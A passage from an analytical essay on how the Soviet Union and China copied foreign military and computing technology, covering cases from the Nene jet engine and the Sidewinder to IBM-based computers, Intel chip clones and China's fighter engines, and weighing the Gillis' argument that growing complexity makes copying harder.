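The VK-1, an enlarged Soviet version of the Nene, is the more impressive engine. Hoyt Vandenberg, a US Air Force general, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that it was "a very marked improvement" on the Nene and superior to any American jet engine. It gave 19 per cent more thrust than the Nene but weighed 20 per cent more, so its thrust-to-weight ratio was about the same. The extra thrust was still useful to a fighter pilot, and Soviet engineers could hardly have enlarged the Nene without understanding it.

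Mikoyan's bureau built its new fighter, the MiG-15, around the Nene. The prototype first flew on 30 December 1947, according to Placha Hetman, who says it had a Soviet-made engine. It more likely had a British one, because by his own account the Derwent copy first ran a day later, and other historians date Soviet production of the Nene to 1948. Besides providing an engine to copy, the purchase therefore let Mikoyan test his aircraft while the factories were still learning to make its engine.

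Soviet squadrons had the MiG-15 by October 1949. Within about a year there were hundreds, and factories were building more than 200 a month. Over Korea the MiG outclassed every propeller-driven American fighter and the first American jets. It was 100 miles an hour faster than the F-80C, and only the F-86 Sabre could match it. American pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, perhaps because they had better training and command. In November 1951 a British air minister told Parliament that captured parts showed the engines were copies of the Nene, some with increased thrust (Hansard, 1951).

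The Air Ministry was right that Rolls-Royce would stay ahead, and by the early 1950s the company's new Avon was replacing engines of the Nene type. But the Avon did not help American pilots over Korea, who had to fight with the aircraft already in their squadrons. President Trump's case for selling Blackwell once Nvidia has something better has the same weakness.

### What the Soviets would have flown without the Nene

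When the British jet engines arrived, the Soviet Union was already copying two German wartime models. It also had a jet engine designer of its own, Arkhip Lyulka, and German engineers who were developing larger engines.

Soviet copies of German jet engines were in production but too weak for a fighter like the MiG-15. Factories at Ufa built about 1,300 copies of the Junkers Jumo 004 between 1946 and 1948, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-10A*, while other factories copied the BMW 003. Lyulka's own engine was further from production. Harrison (2004) judges in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, a study based on Soviet archives, that in 1945 Lyulka was roughly where the British pioneer Frank Whittle had been in 1939, with an engine ready to test on the ground but not in the air. A Lyulka engine powered an experimental fighter in 1947.

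The serious alternative was the German 012B engine. In October 1946 Stalin had nearly 3,000 German rocket and aviation specialists deported to the Soviet Union. More than 650 of them were soon working at Experimental Plant No. 2 on the Volga, which had more than a thousand railway wagons' worth of mostly captured machinery. They spent much of their first two years on the Jumo 012, a large engine that Junkers had begun in Germany.

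Its compressor was axial, pushing air straight through rows of small blades. The Nene's was centrifugal, with a single wheel that flings air outwards. Axial engines are slimmer and leave more room for growth, which is why the industry later adopted them, but their many blades can vibrate and crack. The plant lacked the precision instruments needed to find out why.

Sobolev and Khazanov describe the tests of the 012B engine in *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*. In June 1948 a bearing failed after 28 hours, and in July cracks appeared in the blades. By the end of the year the engine had begun its official 100-hour test, and in the 94th hour a turbine blade broke. The 012B gave almost the same thrust as the Nene but weighed one and a half times as much. The Soviets, who now had a copy of the Nene in production, dropped the 012B.

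The Nene did end Soviet work on the 012B, one of their German axial engines, so Low was wrong when he told Parliament that he could find no justification for claiming such a diversion. But this doesn't show that the sale did the Soviets a disservice. The 012B was heavier and less reliable, and giving it up did them little harm in the long run. On May Day 1954 they showed new bombers with axial engines that appeared to be far more powerful than the Avon. British officials had spent much of the previous two years designing safeguards against Soviet theft of the Avon, and had even considered chaining spare engines to the floor.

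The 012B's failure in its 94th hour suggests that the engine was nearly usable. If its designers had fixed the blades by mid-1949, and the factories had then needed as long as they did with the Nene copy, Soviet squadrons would have had fighters with the 012B in early 1951, a little over a year after they actually received the MiG-15. Allowing for further trouble, a delay of about two years seems right, and the heavier engine would have made the fighter worse. British ministers similarly estimated that Britain had led by about five years in 1946 and that the sale cut this lead by about two. They were Conservatives blaming a Labour government, so they had no motive to understate the sale's effect. Claims that the Soviets would have needed at least five years to develop an engine of this size seem to overlook the 012B.

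A two-year delay would have mattered a great deal because of the Korean War, which lasted from June 1950 to July 1953. If squadrons had arrived only in late 1951, the MiG-15 or something like it would have missed the first year of fighting. Nobody in London could have known this in 1946, though Bevin at least foresaw that copies would come, and sooner than his colleagues assumed.

The 012B also complicates the Bucy panel's ranking, which put teaching near the top and products alone near the bottom. At Plant No. 2 the Soviets had the German designers, their documents and their machines, yet after two years they had achieved less than Klimov did with a few dozen purchased engines. The Nene was a finished, working design, while German industry had never put the half-developed Jumo 012 into production. A good example can evidently be worth more than good teachers of an unfinished technology.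 The Germans were more useful later, when they helped create the enormous turboprop engine of the Tu-95 bomber.

### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The MiG-17, the successor to the MiG-15, used an afterburning version of the VK-1 engine. On 24 September 1958, Sabres from Taiwan fired American Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s, the first combat use of guided air-to-air missiles. By the usual account, one Sidewinder lodged in a MiG without exploding, and the pilot landed with it. China handed the missile to the Soviet Union after some delay.

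The result was the K-13, which NATO called the AA-2 Atoll. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) lists it as a copy of the Sidewinder, and the two missiles looked alike. Soviet MiG-21 fighters were carrying it by the early 1960s, so the work took two or three years. Like the early Sidewinder, it worked mainly from behind the target, where its seeker could detect the hot exhaust.

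A single missile was enough partly because the Sidewinder was simple. Its seeker detects the heat of an engine and steers towards it. Small notched wheels on the tail fins, spun by the passing air, act as gyroscopes and stop the missile from rolling. An engineer who had never thought of this solution could understand it within minutes of seeing it. The heat detector was harder to copy because, like the Nene's blades, it depends on a specially prepared material.

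The Soviets already had an air-to-air missile in service, though the pilot had to guide it by keeping his radar beam on the target, and they were working on heat-seeking weapons for larger interceptors. They would probably have had a light heat-seeking missile some time in the 1960s anyway. Copying may plausibly have saved them two or three years, but that estimate is more of a guess than the one for the Nene, because the test results of the Nene's rival engine survive.

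### Why these copies succeeded

All these designs were simple by later standards. The B-29 had a huge number of parts, but a skilled workshop could measure most of them and make equivalents. The Nene had one compressor wheel, nine combustion chambers and a single-stage turbine, and only a few of its components, above all the blades, were hard to copy. Engineers can concentrate on the difficult parts of a product when they already know how to make nearly everything else in it.

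The Soviets also had industries that made similar products. Klimov is the best example. Before he went to Britain, he had run the Ufa plant that was putting the Jumo 004 into production, so he had already organised the manufacture of one foreign jet engine before taking on another. An industry without that experience would have learned much less from the same 55 engines. Even with it, the Soviets struggled with the alloy. Decades later, Chinese engineers copying Russian fighters also found the engine the hardest part.

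Stalin's personal interest counted for at least as much. Tupolev could call on scores of design bureaus, dozens of research institutes and hundreds of factories, and workers at Kazan put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Jet engines received similar attention. In early 1946 the authorities arrested leaders of the air force and the aircraft industry, partly because Stalin thought Soviet aviation was falling behind. By 1947 the industry's plan listed 48 engine projects, 38 of them for jets or rockets, each with its own government decree and deadline. No state can commit such resources to everything it wants to copy, and very few of the requirements that the VPK's collectors later met can have had hundreds of factories working on them.

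The value of a copy also depends on how long the design stays useful, because the copy is out of date by the time it enters service. The Nene stayed useful for years. Wigg called it obsolete in 1953, but Poland began making the RD-45, the Soviet copy, in 1955. Poland paid the Soviets for a licence, though they had never paid Rolls-Royce for one. The B-29 did worse. Hanson Baldwin, the military analyst of the *New York Times*, wrote of Korea that when MiGs broke through the escorting fighters, they shot down or damaged a B-29 "nearly every time". American jets could presumably have done the same to the Soviet copy, the Tu-4. The Soviets went on using the Tu-4 as a tanker, a missile carrier and a flying test bed, and in 1951 they used one to test two of the German engineers' turboprops.

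## Why complex weapons became harder to copy

A Soviet copy of the B-29 flew less than two years after Stalin ordered it. China has owned Russian Su-27 fighters, with working engines, since the early 1990s. But its new fighters were not all entering service with Chinese engines until 2019, according to StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020). China took longer even though it had more money than Stalin's Soviet Union, easier access to foreign machinery, and hackers as well as spies.

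Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich argue that weapons became harder to copy because they became more complex. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) disputes the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea of the "advantage of backwardness". On this view, a country that is behind can use what the leaders have worked out, which saves it research money and helps it avoid their dead ends, and it can spend the savings on improving the product. The Gillis find this assumption throughout international relations scholarship. They ask why, if copying is easy, any state pays for innovation instead of waiting for others to do it.

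They argue that the advantage exists only if the imitator can easily build up the industry it needs and if it obtains the innovator's know-how before the weapon is obsolete. Around 1900, an industrial country could usually do both. In 1905 Japan's navy sailed mostly British-built warships, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

### Parts, tolerances and software

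Gilli and Gilli say that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The difficulty comes from the way parts affect one another. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers can't always tell in advance which ones will. For example, Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019) that a perfect component may corrode too fast because of the metal next to it.

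The part counts are uncertain, presumably because they depend on what is counted as a part. Tupolev's engineers reportedly remade over 100,000 components for the Tu-4 in the 1940s, more than the Gillis give for a combat aircraft of the 1950s.

The need for greater precision is better evidence that weapons became harder to copy. Tupolev could use slightly thicker or thinner aluminium and still have a good bomber. On the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface were enough to make the aircraft visible to radar. Software has grown even faster than the number of parts, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Engineers who have a foreign fighter can measure its wing, but they can't work out how its code works by measuring the aircraft.

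All this raises the absorptive capacity that an imitator needs, and civilian industry now supplies less of that capacity. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of starting work on it. A modern car maker has no reason to know about stealth coatings. The point about civilian industry is specific to weapons and fits AI chips poorly, since chips are also complex but come from an enormous civilian industry.

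### What stolen files leave out

One person can no longer know everything needed to build a complex weapon. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works and had led the design of the U-2 and the SR-71, thought the F-117 would never fly because of its shape. He was right about the shape, but the aircraft flew because its software corrected its path many times a second. Dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing that kind of software. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one engineer gets a very small share of the know-how.

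Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen blueprints may also be out of date, contain instructions that make no sense to outsiders, or not explain how to make a material or fit the parts together. And engineers don't write everything down. When the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident warheads in the 1990s, nobody could reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that the United States had made in the 1980s, because few records survived and the staff had retired or left. Recovering it took about ten years. The cost was more than $90 million according to the Gillis' article, and $69 million according to their shorter Washington Post version, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019).

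The F-18 radar case seems to contradict the Gillis, because the Soviets estimated that stolen documents had saved them five years of radar development. But the Gillis also write in The Washington Post that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. Soviet radar designers were probably in that position. The Gillis concede a lot here, because a rival that keeps working will eventually be almost there too.

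### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two rising powers. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and its turbines and big guns of a single calibre made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of serious experience in building warships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had also obstructed research on turbines because he feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support. German yards kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905, although they had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903.

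Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. By 1911 its companies were making turbines at least as good as British ones, and by 1915 its rangefinding was at least as good too. Krupp's six-inch armour gave roughly the same protection as eight-inch British plate. The Gillis also cite the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where by their figures 2.3 per cent of German shells hit, against 2.45 per cent of British ones. Visibility, training and luck also affected those rates, so they are weaker evidence about the equipment than the comparisons of armour and turbines.

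China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and should have had an easier time. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia and Israel had taught Chinese engineers a good deal, and most of the world's large jet engine makers had set up in the country. The Gillis chose China because if copying was still hard under these conditions, it should be hard for almost anyone.

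The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Both took about twenty years to develop, so copying saved no time. The Gillis also thought the J-20 inferior to the F-22. Its sides, rear and canards (small wings in front of the main ones) reflected too much radar, its engines were too weak, and its flight-control software reportedly had faults. It cost $100–120 million, compared with about $143 million for the F-22. The Gillis put this saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though by their own figures it was 16 to 30. Unit price is a poor guide to what copying saved in any case, because Chinese wages are lower and most of the benefit of stolen designs should appear in the research budget.

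Some of their evidence on the J-20 is thin. Several details come from anonymous sources. They had almost no evidence on the radar or the software that combines data from different sensors, and inferred that these must be weak because China was having trouble with the simpler flight-control software.

A more serious problem is that the two countries started from different levels. The Gillis describe both as having had relatively low absorptive capacity, but Germany in 1906 made better armour plate than Britain, while China in the late 1990s could build on its own only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China had perhaps thirty or forty years to make up, compared with just a few for Germany. This must explain some of the difference between Germany's five years and China's twenty. Complexity probably explains much of the rest, but the comparison cannot show how much.

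The Gillis' hardest test has no such gap. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had ended six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion. The figure combines the cost of recovering lost know-how with ordinary expenses such as tooling, which reopening a closed factory would require even if everyone remembered how to make the product. It is therefore an imperfect measure of how hard it is to copy one's own aircraft with every document available.

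### Objections and replies

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article, and the Gillis replied to them, in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (*International Security*, 2019). The Gillis had quoted Horowitz as someone who did not think specific technologies were hard to copy, and who warned that military technology might become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products.

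In a debate with the Gillis in *The Diplomat*, the political scientist Robert Farley wondered whether the *Dreadnought* was simply an easy kind of innovation to copy. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis accept that some innovations are easier to copy than others of the same period, but think 150 years of growing complexity matters far more. It is hard to prove either side wrong with only one case from each era.

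Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis reply that second place may be worth little, because a small flaw can let enemy radar find the aircraft. They add that stealth has spread very slowly. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, yet thirty years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had fielded a bomber like the B-2. Their point about second place is fair when the opponent is the United States, but it is a poor one for China's neighbours, whose air forces mostly have older fighters and for whom even a second-best stealth aircraft is a serious threat.

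Farley's most important objection for this question is that export controls and intellectual property law may also have slowed China down, in which case complexity would explain less of the delay (*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, The Diplomat, 2019). The Gillis' comparison of Imperial Germany with China doesn't separate these causes, because Germany could buy a British rangefinder and test it, whereas no American company could sell China a stealth coating.

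Gady asked whether China needs to match such expensive weapons, when an anti-ship missile costs about $1 million and an American aircraft carrier costs $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that China is building carriers and fighters as well, so it evidently doesn't think missiles are enough. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis that year concluded that China also falls short in its imitation because it attributes American success to the technology and overlooks how the Air Force combines stealth with its other aircraft.

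Mauro Gilli said that some skills take decades to acquire however much a government wants them, and that China's best engines were still exploding in ground tests after more than $20 billion of investment. He was responding to the objection that a state with enough political will finds a way, which the Gillis told Gady was the most common one.

### China's Su-27s

The Su-27 is a large twin-engined fighter that the Soviet Union introduced in the 1980s. In 1995 China paid $2.5 billion for the right to build 200, according to StrategyPage's *Chinese Engines Travel A Trail Of Tears* (2014). Russia was to supply the engines and electronics, and China would make the rest from Russian plans. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the aircraft and produce some key materials.

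The deal collapsed after China had built 95. StrategyPage writes that Russia cancelled it, complaining that China was using what it had learned to build its own fighter, while the Gillis say that China broke it in 2004. China then made an unlicensed version, the J-11B, with Chinese electronics and eventually a Chinese engine, the WS-10.

China had much more success copying the Su-27's airframe than making an engine for it. By 2014 it could build more copies of the fighter than it had reliable engines for. Its WS-10 engine had been in development since about 1990 and borrowed a lot from the Su-27's Russian engine, the AL-31F. But at one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, against every 400 for the Russian ones. A fighter flying 150 hours a year would have needed new or rebuilt engines five times a year instead of once every 32 months.

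In 2010 China announced that the WS-10A would replace the Russian engine in another fighter, the J-10. The next year it ordered 123 more Russian engines, as StrategyPage reported at the time. Erickson (2011) explained that Chinese manufacturers were struggling to keep quality consistent as they scaled up production, and named turbine blades and process standardisation as weak points. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a much improved descendant of the aircraft it had copied.

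China wanted the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, for its aircraft carriers. It got one from Ukraine in the early 2000s, without the Russian training that had come with the Su-27 licence, and flew its own version, the J-15, in 2009. Chinese carriers at the time launched aircraft from a ramp, so a fighter had to take off using only its own engines. The J-15 could do so only with half its fuel or a much smaller load of missiles. The Gillis blame its flight-control software for several fatal accidents, and in about 2018 the authorities reportedly began looking for another aircraft to replace it. However, China has kept the design and now has a new version, the J-15B.

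China learned to build the Su-27's airframe in about ten years, with Russia teaching it how. Russia sold China the engines without teaching it to make them, and China needed about 24 years from the licence to bring its own engine into general use in new fighters. This fits the Bucy panel's view that teaching transfers far more technology than selling products does, although the engine would have been harder to build than the airframe even if Russia had taught China how.

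### Why a turbine blade is hard to reproduce

The AL-31F and WS-10 are turbofans, jet engines with a fan at the front that sends some of the air around the hot core. The turbine blades sit just behind the burning fuel, where the gas in a modern fighter engine is hotter than the blades' melting point. The blades survive because cooler air flows through channels inside them and out through rows of tiny holes, covering the surface with a thin film of air. Part of the blade overheats if the holes are too narrow, and the engine wastes air that should be producing thrust if they are too wide.

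The blades must also resist creep, the slow stretching that ruined the Soviet substitute for the Nene's blades. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at very high temperatures it tends to give way along the boundaries between them. Makers of the best engines therefore cast each blade as a single crystal. They pour molten alloy into a ceramic mould, around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels. They then lower the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom lets only one crystal through, and this crystal grows until it fills the mould. Workers then dissolve the core, drill the holes and coat the blade.

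An engineer who cuts open a foreign turbine blade can measure the channels, analyse the alloy and determine the crystal's orientation, but cannot tell from it how fast the foundry lowered the mould, how it kept the core from shifting, or how many blades its inspectors rejected. The engineer has to learn this by casting blades and testing them until they fail, and a wrong setting can produce blades that look perfect but crack after fifty hours.

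An engine maker also has to produce good blades consistently. Suppose a turbine has 70 blades and each has a 99 per cent chance of being sound. Only about 49 per cent of engines will have no bad blades. If each blade's chance of being sound rises to 99.9 per cent, that figure rises to 93 per cent. A factory building hundreds of engines can't rely on picking out its best blades, as a laboratory can, which is probably why the WS-10 ran into trouble as production grew.

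### The engines in 2026

Variants of the WS-10 now power most of China's newer fighters. Early J-20s flew with the Russian AL-31F and later ones with the WS-10C, which VPK.name's *Полноценное пятое поколение* (2026) describes as essentially a deep modernisation of the AL-31. The J-20 was always meant to use the more powerful WS-15. One exploded on the ground in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said there was no fundamental solution to the engine's problems.

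Chinese engineers evidently found one. A J-20 first flew with two WS-15s in June 2023, and the first series-built aircraft with the engine flew on 27 December 2025, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud in *Китай направи пробив*, which relies on Military Watch Magazine. Late in development, the main difficulty was again maintaining quality in mass production, this time for the single-crystal blades and the discs that hold them. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* (2026) reported that the new version, the J-20A, was in series production, and put each engine's thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons. The F-22's engine produces 156 kilonewtons.

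These reports are based largely on photographs of unpainted aircraft and on unofficial figures. The shape of a nozzle can show which engine a fighter has, but not how many hours the engine runs between overhauls. The false start with the J-10 in 2010 is a good reason not to call the WS-15 reliable until squadrons have flown it for a few years.

If the engine works, the Gillis were too confident about how long China's difficulties would last, and their critics' argument about political will is stronger than it seemed in 2019. But the Gillis claimed that a rival can't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that China was bound to fail, and the WS-15 supports that claim. China had been working on engines of this type since the 1980s. The Gillis put its spending on a fighter engine at $22 billion for 2010 to 2015 alone, though Erickson reported in 2011 that the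 state aircraft company, AVIC, planned to spend only about $1.5 billion on jet engine research over five years.

China copied and invested steadily at the same time, so it is hard to tell which explains its success. The Russian AL-31F engine gave the designers of the WS-10 a working example, and the industry that spent decades learning to make the WS-10 properly went on to build the WS-15. Without the AL-31F they might have needed longer, but nobody knows how much.

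For most of this time the delay did little to protect anyone from Chinese fighters, because Russia kept selling China the engines it couldn't make itself. But Russia had no engine of the right class to sell for the J-20, because it was still waiting for a new engine for its own stealth fighter. So from 2017 until at least the end of 2025, Chinese pilots flew the J-20 with weaker engines than its designers had intended.

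## Soviet copies of Western computers and chips

A good fighter engine stays useful for decades, so the WS-10 was still worth putting into new aircraft after China had spent more than twenty years on it. Computers become outdated much sooner, but from the late 1960s the Soviet Union based its main line of computers on American ones, and it also copied American chips. Its engineers had working examples of much of what they copied, and often documents too, but they remained years behind. People disagree about how much of the gap was due to Western export controls.

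### The decision to copy IBM

In the 1960s Soviet institutes designed several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. A factory that switched to a computer from another family had to rewrite its software. IBM addressed the same problem in 1964 by announcing System/360, a range of small and large computers that shared an instruction set. An instruction set is the list of basic operations a computer can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Programs are sequences of these operations, so a program written for one System/360 model could run on others.

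At the end of the decade the Soviet Union and its East European allies adopted IBM's instruction set for their own series of computers, called the Unified System (ES EVM, from its Russian initials) or Ryad ("series"). The first generation followed System/360 and the second its successor, System/370. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes the choice as low-risk, because the design had already succeeded commercially. The choice spared the Soviets much of the research cost and most of the cost of writing software.

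IBM's software was a good reason to copy its computers, because programs are easy to duplicate. The CIA thought a team of engineers would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, while even a novice could copy a program as soon as he had it. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978, some of it under new names.

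The hardware had to come from Soviet and East European factories. An instruction set specifies the result of an addition but not the circuits that produce it, so the bloc's engineers still had to design and build processors, memory, disk drives and tape drives, though they had some help. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet radio ministry, which made large computers, asked the KGB in the mid-1970s for technical documents on several System/370 models.

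Customers received the first Ryad computers of each generation about seven to eight years after the corresponding IBM models. The CIA thought ordinary users were about four years further behind, given how many computers the factories made, how well they worked and their price relative to performance. One model, the ES-1060, slipped from the first generation to the second partly because its fast circuits overheated. Disk drives were about ten years behind. The bloc's best tape drives in 1984 matched equipment IBM first released in 1966.

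The Soviets copied smaller computers too. Their SM-3 and SM-4 followed the PDP-11 of the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and ran PDP-11 software unchanged. They came four to five years after the American models. The SM-1 and SM-2 followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's programs, so they lacked the main benefit of copying.

### What happened to Soviet designs

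Critics of the Ryad decision say that it ended a promising line of Soviet computers. Their best example is the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow designed in the mid-1960s and which carried out about a million operations a second. Lebedev opposed copying IBM. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) discusses a broader charge, that the Soviets organised their research for imitation and so made real innovation too expensive. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) suggests that engineers who study a foreign machine may understand what its designers did, but may be badly prepared to take the technology further because they haven't done the design work themselves.

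But Soviet institutes went on designing computers. Lebedev's institute built the Elbrus-1, whose architecture resembled that of an American Burroughs computer from 1970 but was much more ambitious, with up to ten processors. Another Moscow designer, Mikhail Kartsev, built the M-10, which by his account averaged more than five million operations a second. The CIA estimated that the Soviets had made five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979. The American supercomputer company Cray Research, whose machines were more powerful, was delivering about seven a year.

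These Soviet designs had much the same problems as Ryad. A source in 1982 knew of only one Elbrus-1 with more than one processor, perhaps because the operating system could not manage more than two. Slow disks also limited the Elbrus. If the Soviets had rejected IBM's architecture, their designers would have had more practice, but the same industry would have supplied the chips and disks, and users would have lost IBM's software. The Soviets were worse at making computers than at designing them, so the charge against Ryad seems overstated.

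### Copying a chip

To copy a chip, engineers dissolve its casing and photograph the circuit under a microscope, stripping off one layer at a time. They trace the wires in the photographs to find out how the transistors connect, then redraw the patterns for their own factory. As with a turbine blade, the sample shows the layout but not the manufacturing process, which for a chip means the temperatures, gases and timings that the original factory used on each layer.

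The Office of the Secretary of Defense says most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original, and Soviet collectors had obtained many types easily. Its best example is the copy of the Intel 8080A, an early microprocessor that many American military systems used. The Soviets called their version the KR580IK80A, keeping the equivalent of Intel's part number to avoid confusion. The CIA adds that Soviet engineers adapted American microprocessor designs to their own manufacturing processes rather than copying them exactly, much as Tupolev had adapted the B-29 to metric aluminium sheet.

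Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and the CIA lists the Soviet K580 family from 1978, so the lag was about four years. The other lags in this table come directly from the CIA.

| American chip | Soviet counterpart | Earliest Soviet date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8080A | K580 | 1978 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 |

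The lag for the 8086 would be five years if counted from its launch in 1978. All these lags are measured to the first Soviet chips the CIA knew of, and large-scale production could come much later.

The Soviets had earlier copied the Texas Instruments 5400/7400 family of simple logic chips. Each chip contains a few basic circuits, and engineers wire together dozens or hundreds of chips to build a computer or a missile's electronics. Texas Instruments introduced the 5400 series in 1964, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that Soviet strategic and tactical weapons had contained direct copies since the mid-1970s. The gap of about ten years overstates the time needed for copying, because a chip has to be in production for some years before a weapon built with it enters service.

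Soviet factories had particular trouble making dense chips. Many Soviet microprocessors were "bit-slice" devices, which split the processor among several chips that each handle a few bits of every number. Western companies used bit-slice chips where they needed speed. The CIA noticed that the Soviets also used the design in types of chip where it was inefficient and nobody in the West or Japan used it. They probably did this because their factories could make several simple chips more reliably than one complicated chip.

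### The arithmetic of a moving target

If copying takes *L* years and the performance of the best products doubles every *d* years, the copy will be behind the best products by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) when it appears. The number of transistors on the best chips was doubling roughly every two years. With *d* = 2, a copy that takes four years is behind by a factor of 4, and one that takes eight years is behind by a factor of 16.

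Soviet memory chips fit this quite well. The CIA put them three to five years behind American ones. When it made that estimate, American and Japanese factories were producing 256-kilobit chips, while the Soviets had probably begun sample production of a 64-kilobit chip, with a quarter of the capacity, a few years earlier.

If performance doubles every two years, an imitator who always takes four years to copy a design will always have a quarter of the leader's performance. To catch up, he must copy faster or stop copying and improve the design himself. Chris Miller, cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argues that this lag is why the Soviet strategy led to permanent backwardness. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced and equipped a Western plant, Western technology had advanced.

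The formula also helps explain why copying the Nene worked much better. If jet engines had doubled in performance every ten years, a copy that took four years would have been behind by a factor of only 1.3. The Soviets took less time, and Klimov then improved the engine.

But a fourfold lag doesn't always matter. A missile's guidance computer has to do a fixed amount of arithmetic, and once a chip can manage that, a faster one adds little. Soviet engineers also compensated for poor quality by putting three computers on each intercontinental missile, where the Americans used one on the Minuteman and MX. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but according to the CIA, no test had failed because of the computers as a whole. The agency thought the lag did more harm in ballistic missile defence and command networks, where the amount of data to process isn't fixed.

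### The prediction of 1985

The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to get harder as chips became more complex. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more difficult manufacturing steps. They would need more advanced Western equipment and more time for each circuit, so the gap in microelectronics would widen. In the formula, *L* would grow. If it rose from four years to six, the copy would be behind by a factor of eight instead of four.

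Intel's 8080 had about 5,000 transistors, and its 386, introduced in 1985, had 275,000. At a hypothetical rate of one transistor a minute, an engineer would need about two working weeks to trace the 8080 and more than two years to trace the 386. A team could share the work, but its members would then have to fit their pieces together, and a single mistake could ruin the copy.

The CIA similarly forecast that the American lead would grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986. But it said the Soviets could narrow a particular gap for a time if they bought turnkey plants or detailed know-how, as they had done before.

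The figures don't show clearly whether the gap widened. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense put the Western lead in microelectronics at four to six years. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that put the American lead in semiconductors at eight to nine years. The lead can hardly have grown that much in a year. The CIA had also estimated a lead of four to six years for microprocessors in 1985, but its estimates that year compared the dates of first deliveries, and the agency said that counting quantity and quality would add several years. The 1986 estimate may have included those extra years.

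### Why Soviet industry absorbed so little

The Soviets got less from foreign technology than its amount would suggest because, outside a few favoured industries, they were poor at absorbing it. In December 1976, for example, a Japanese company delivered a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an expensive type that keeps its contents without power and resists radiation. The company itself gave up plated-wire memory that year. The Bucy panel had ranked turnkey plants like this one above every other way of transferring technology, and the contract included enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicates. But in its first eighteen months the plant produced fewer than eight million bits of memory, less than 5 per cent of its rated capacity. The CIA reports that the Soviet metals were too poor and that the Japanese machinery was not at fault.

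*Longer Leadtimes*, a 1984 CIA study, surveyed 31 chemical projects and found that the Soviets were slow to put foreign plant into use. They took 6.7 years to get from first inquiry to production, compared with 3.1 to 3.8 years in the West. Negotiation took 1.5 years instead of 0.8, and delivery, construction and installation took 5.2 years instead of 2.3 to 3. The Soviets did not improve over twenty years of dealing with the same Western firms.

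Even so, importing a technology was much faster than developing it at home. A separate survey found that the Soviets took 15 years to develop a new chemical technology themselves, though that figure includes the time the plant took to reach normal capacity, so it exaggerates the difference. But usually only the factory that bought the equipment benefited. Soviet engineers seldom began work on their own version until the imported one was running, two to seven years after someone first took an interest in it. The CIA thought a technology might spread through the whole economy faster if the Soviets developed it themselves.

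Some of the causes were bureaucratic. An import order could need 18 signatures, and the officials who negotiated it often worked far from the factory that wanted the machine. Managers had little reason to hurry, because the state judged them by output and installing new equipment interrupted production. Secrecy made things worse. In 1974 the Soviets imported IBM's Information Management System, a large database program, but refused to let IBM send people to help them use it. The written instructions they relied on were incomplete because IBM had expected to send its staff, and the system never worked well.

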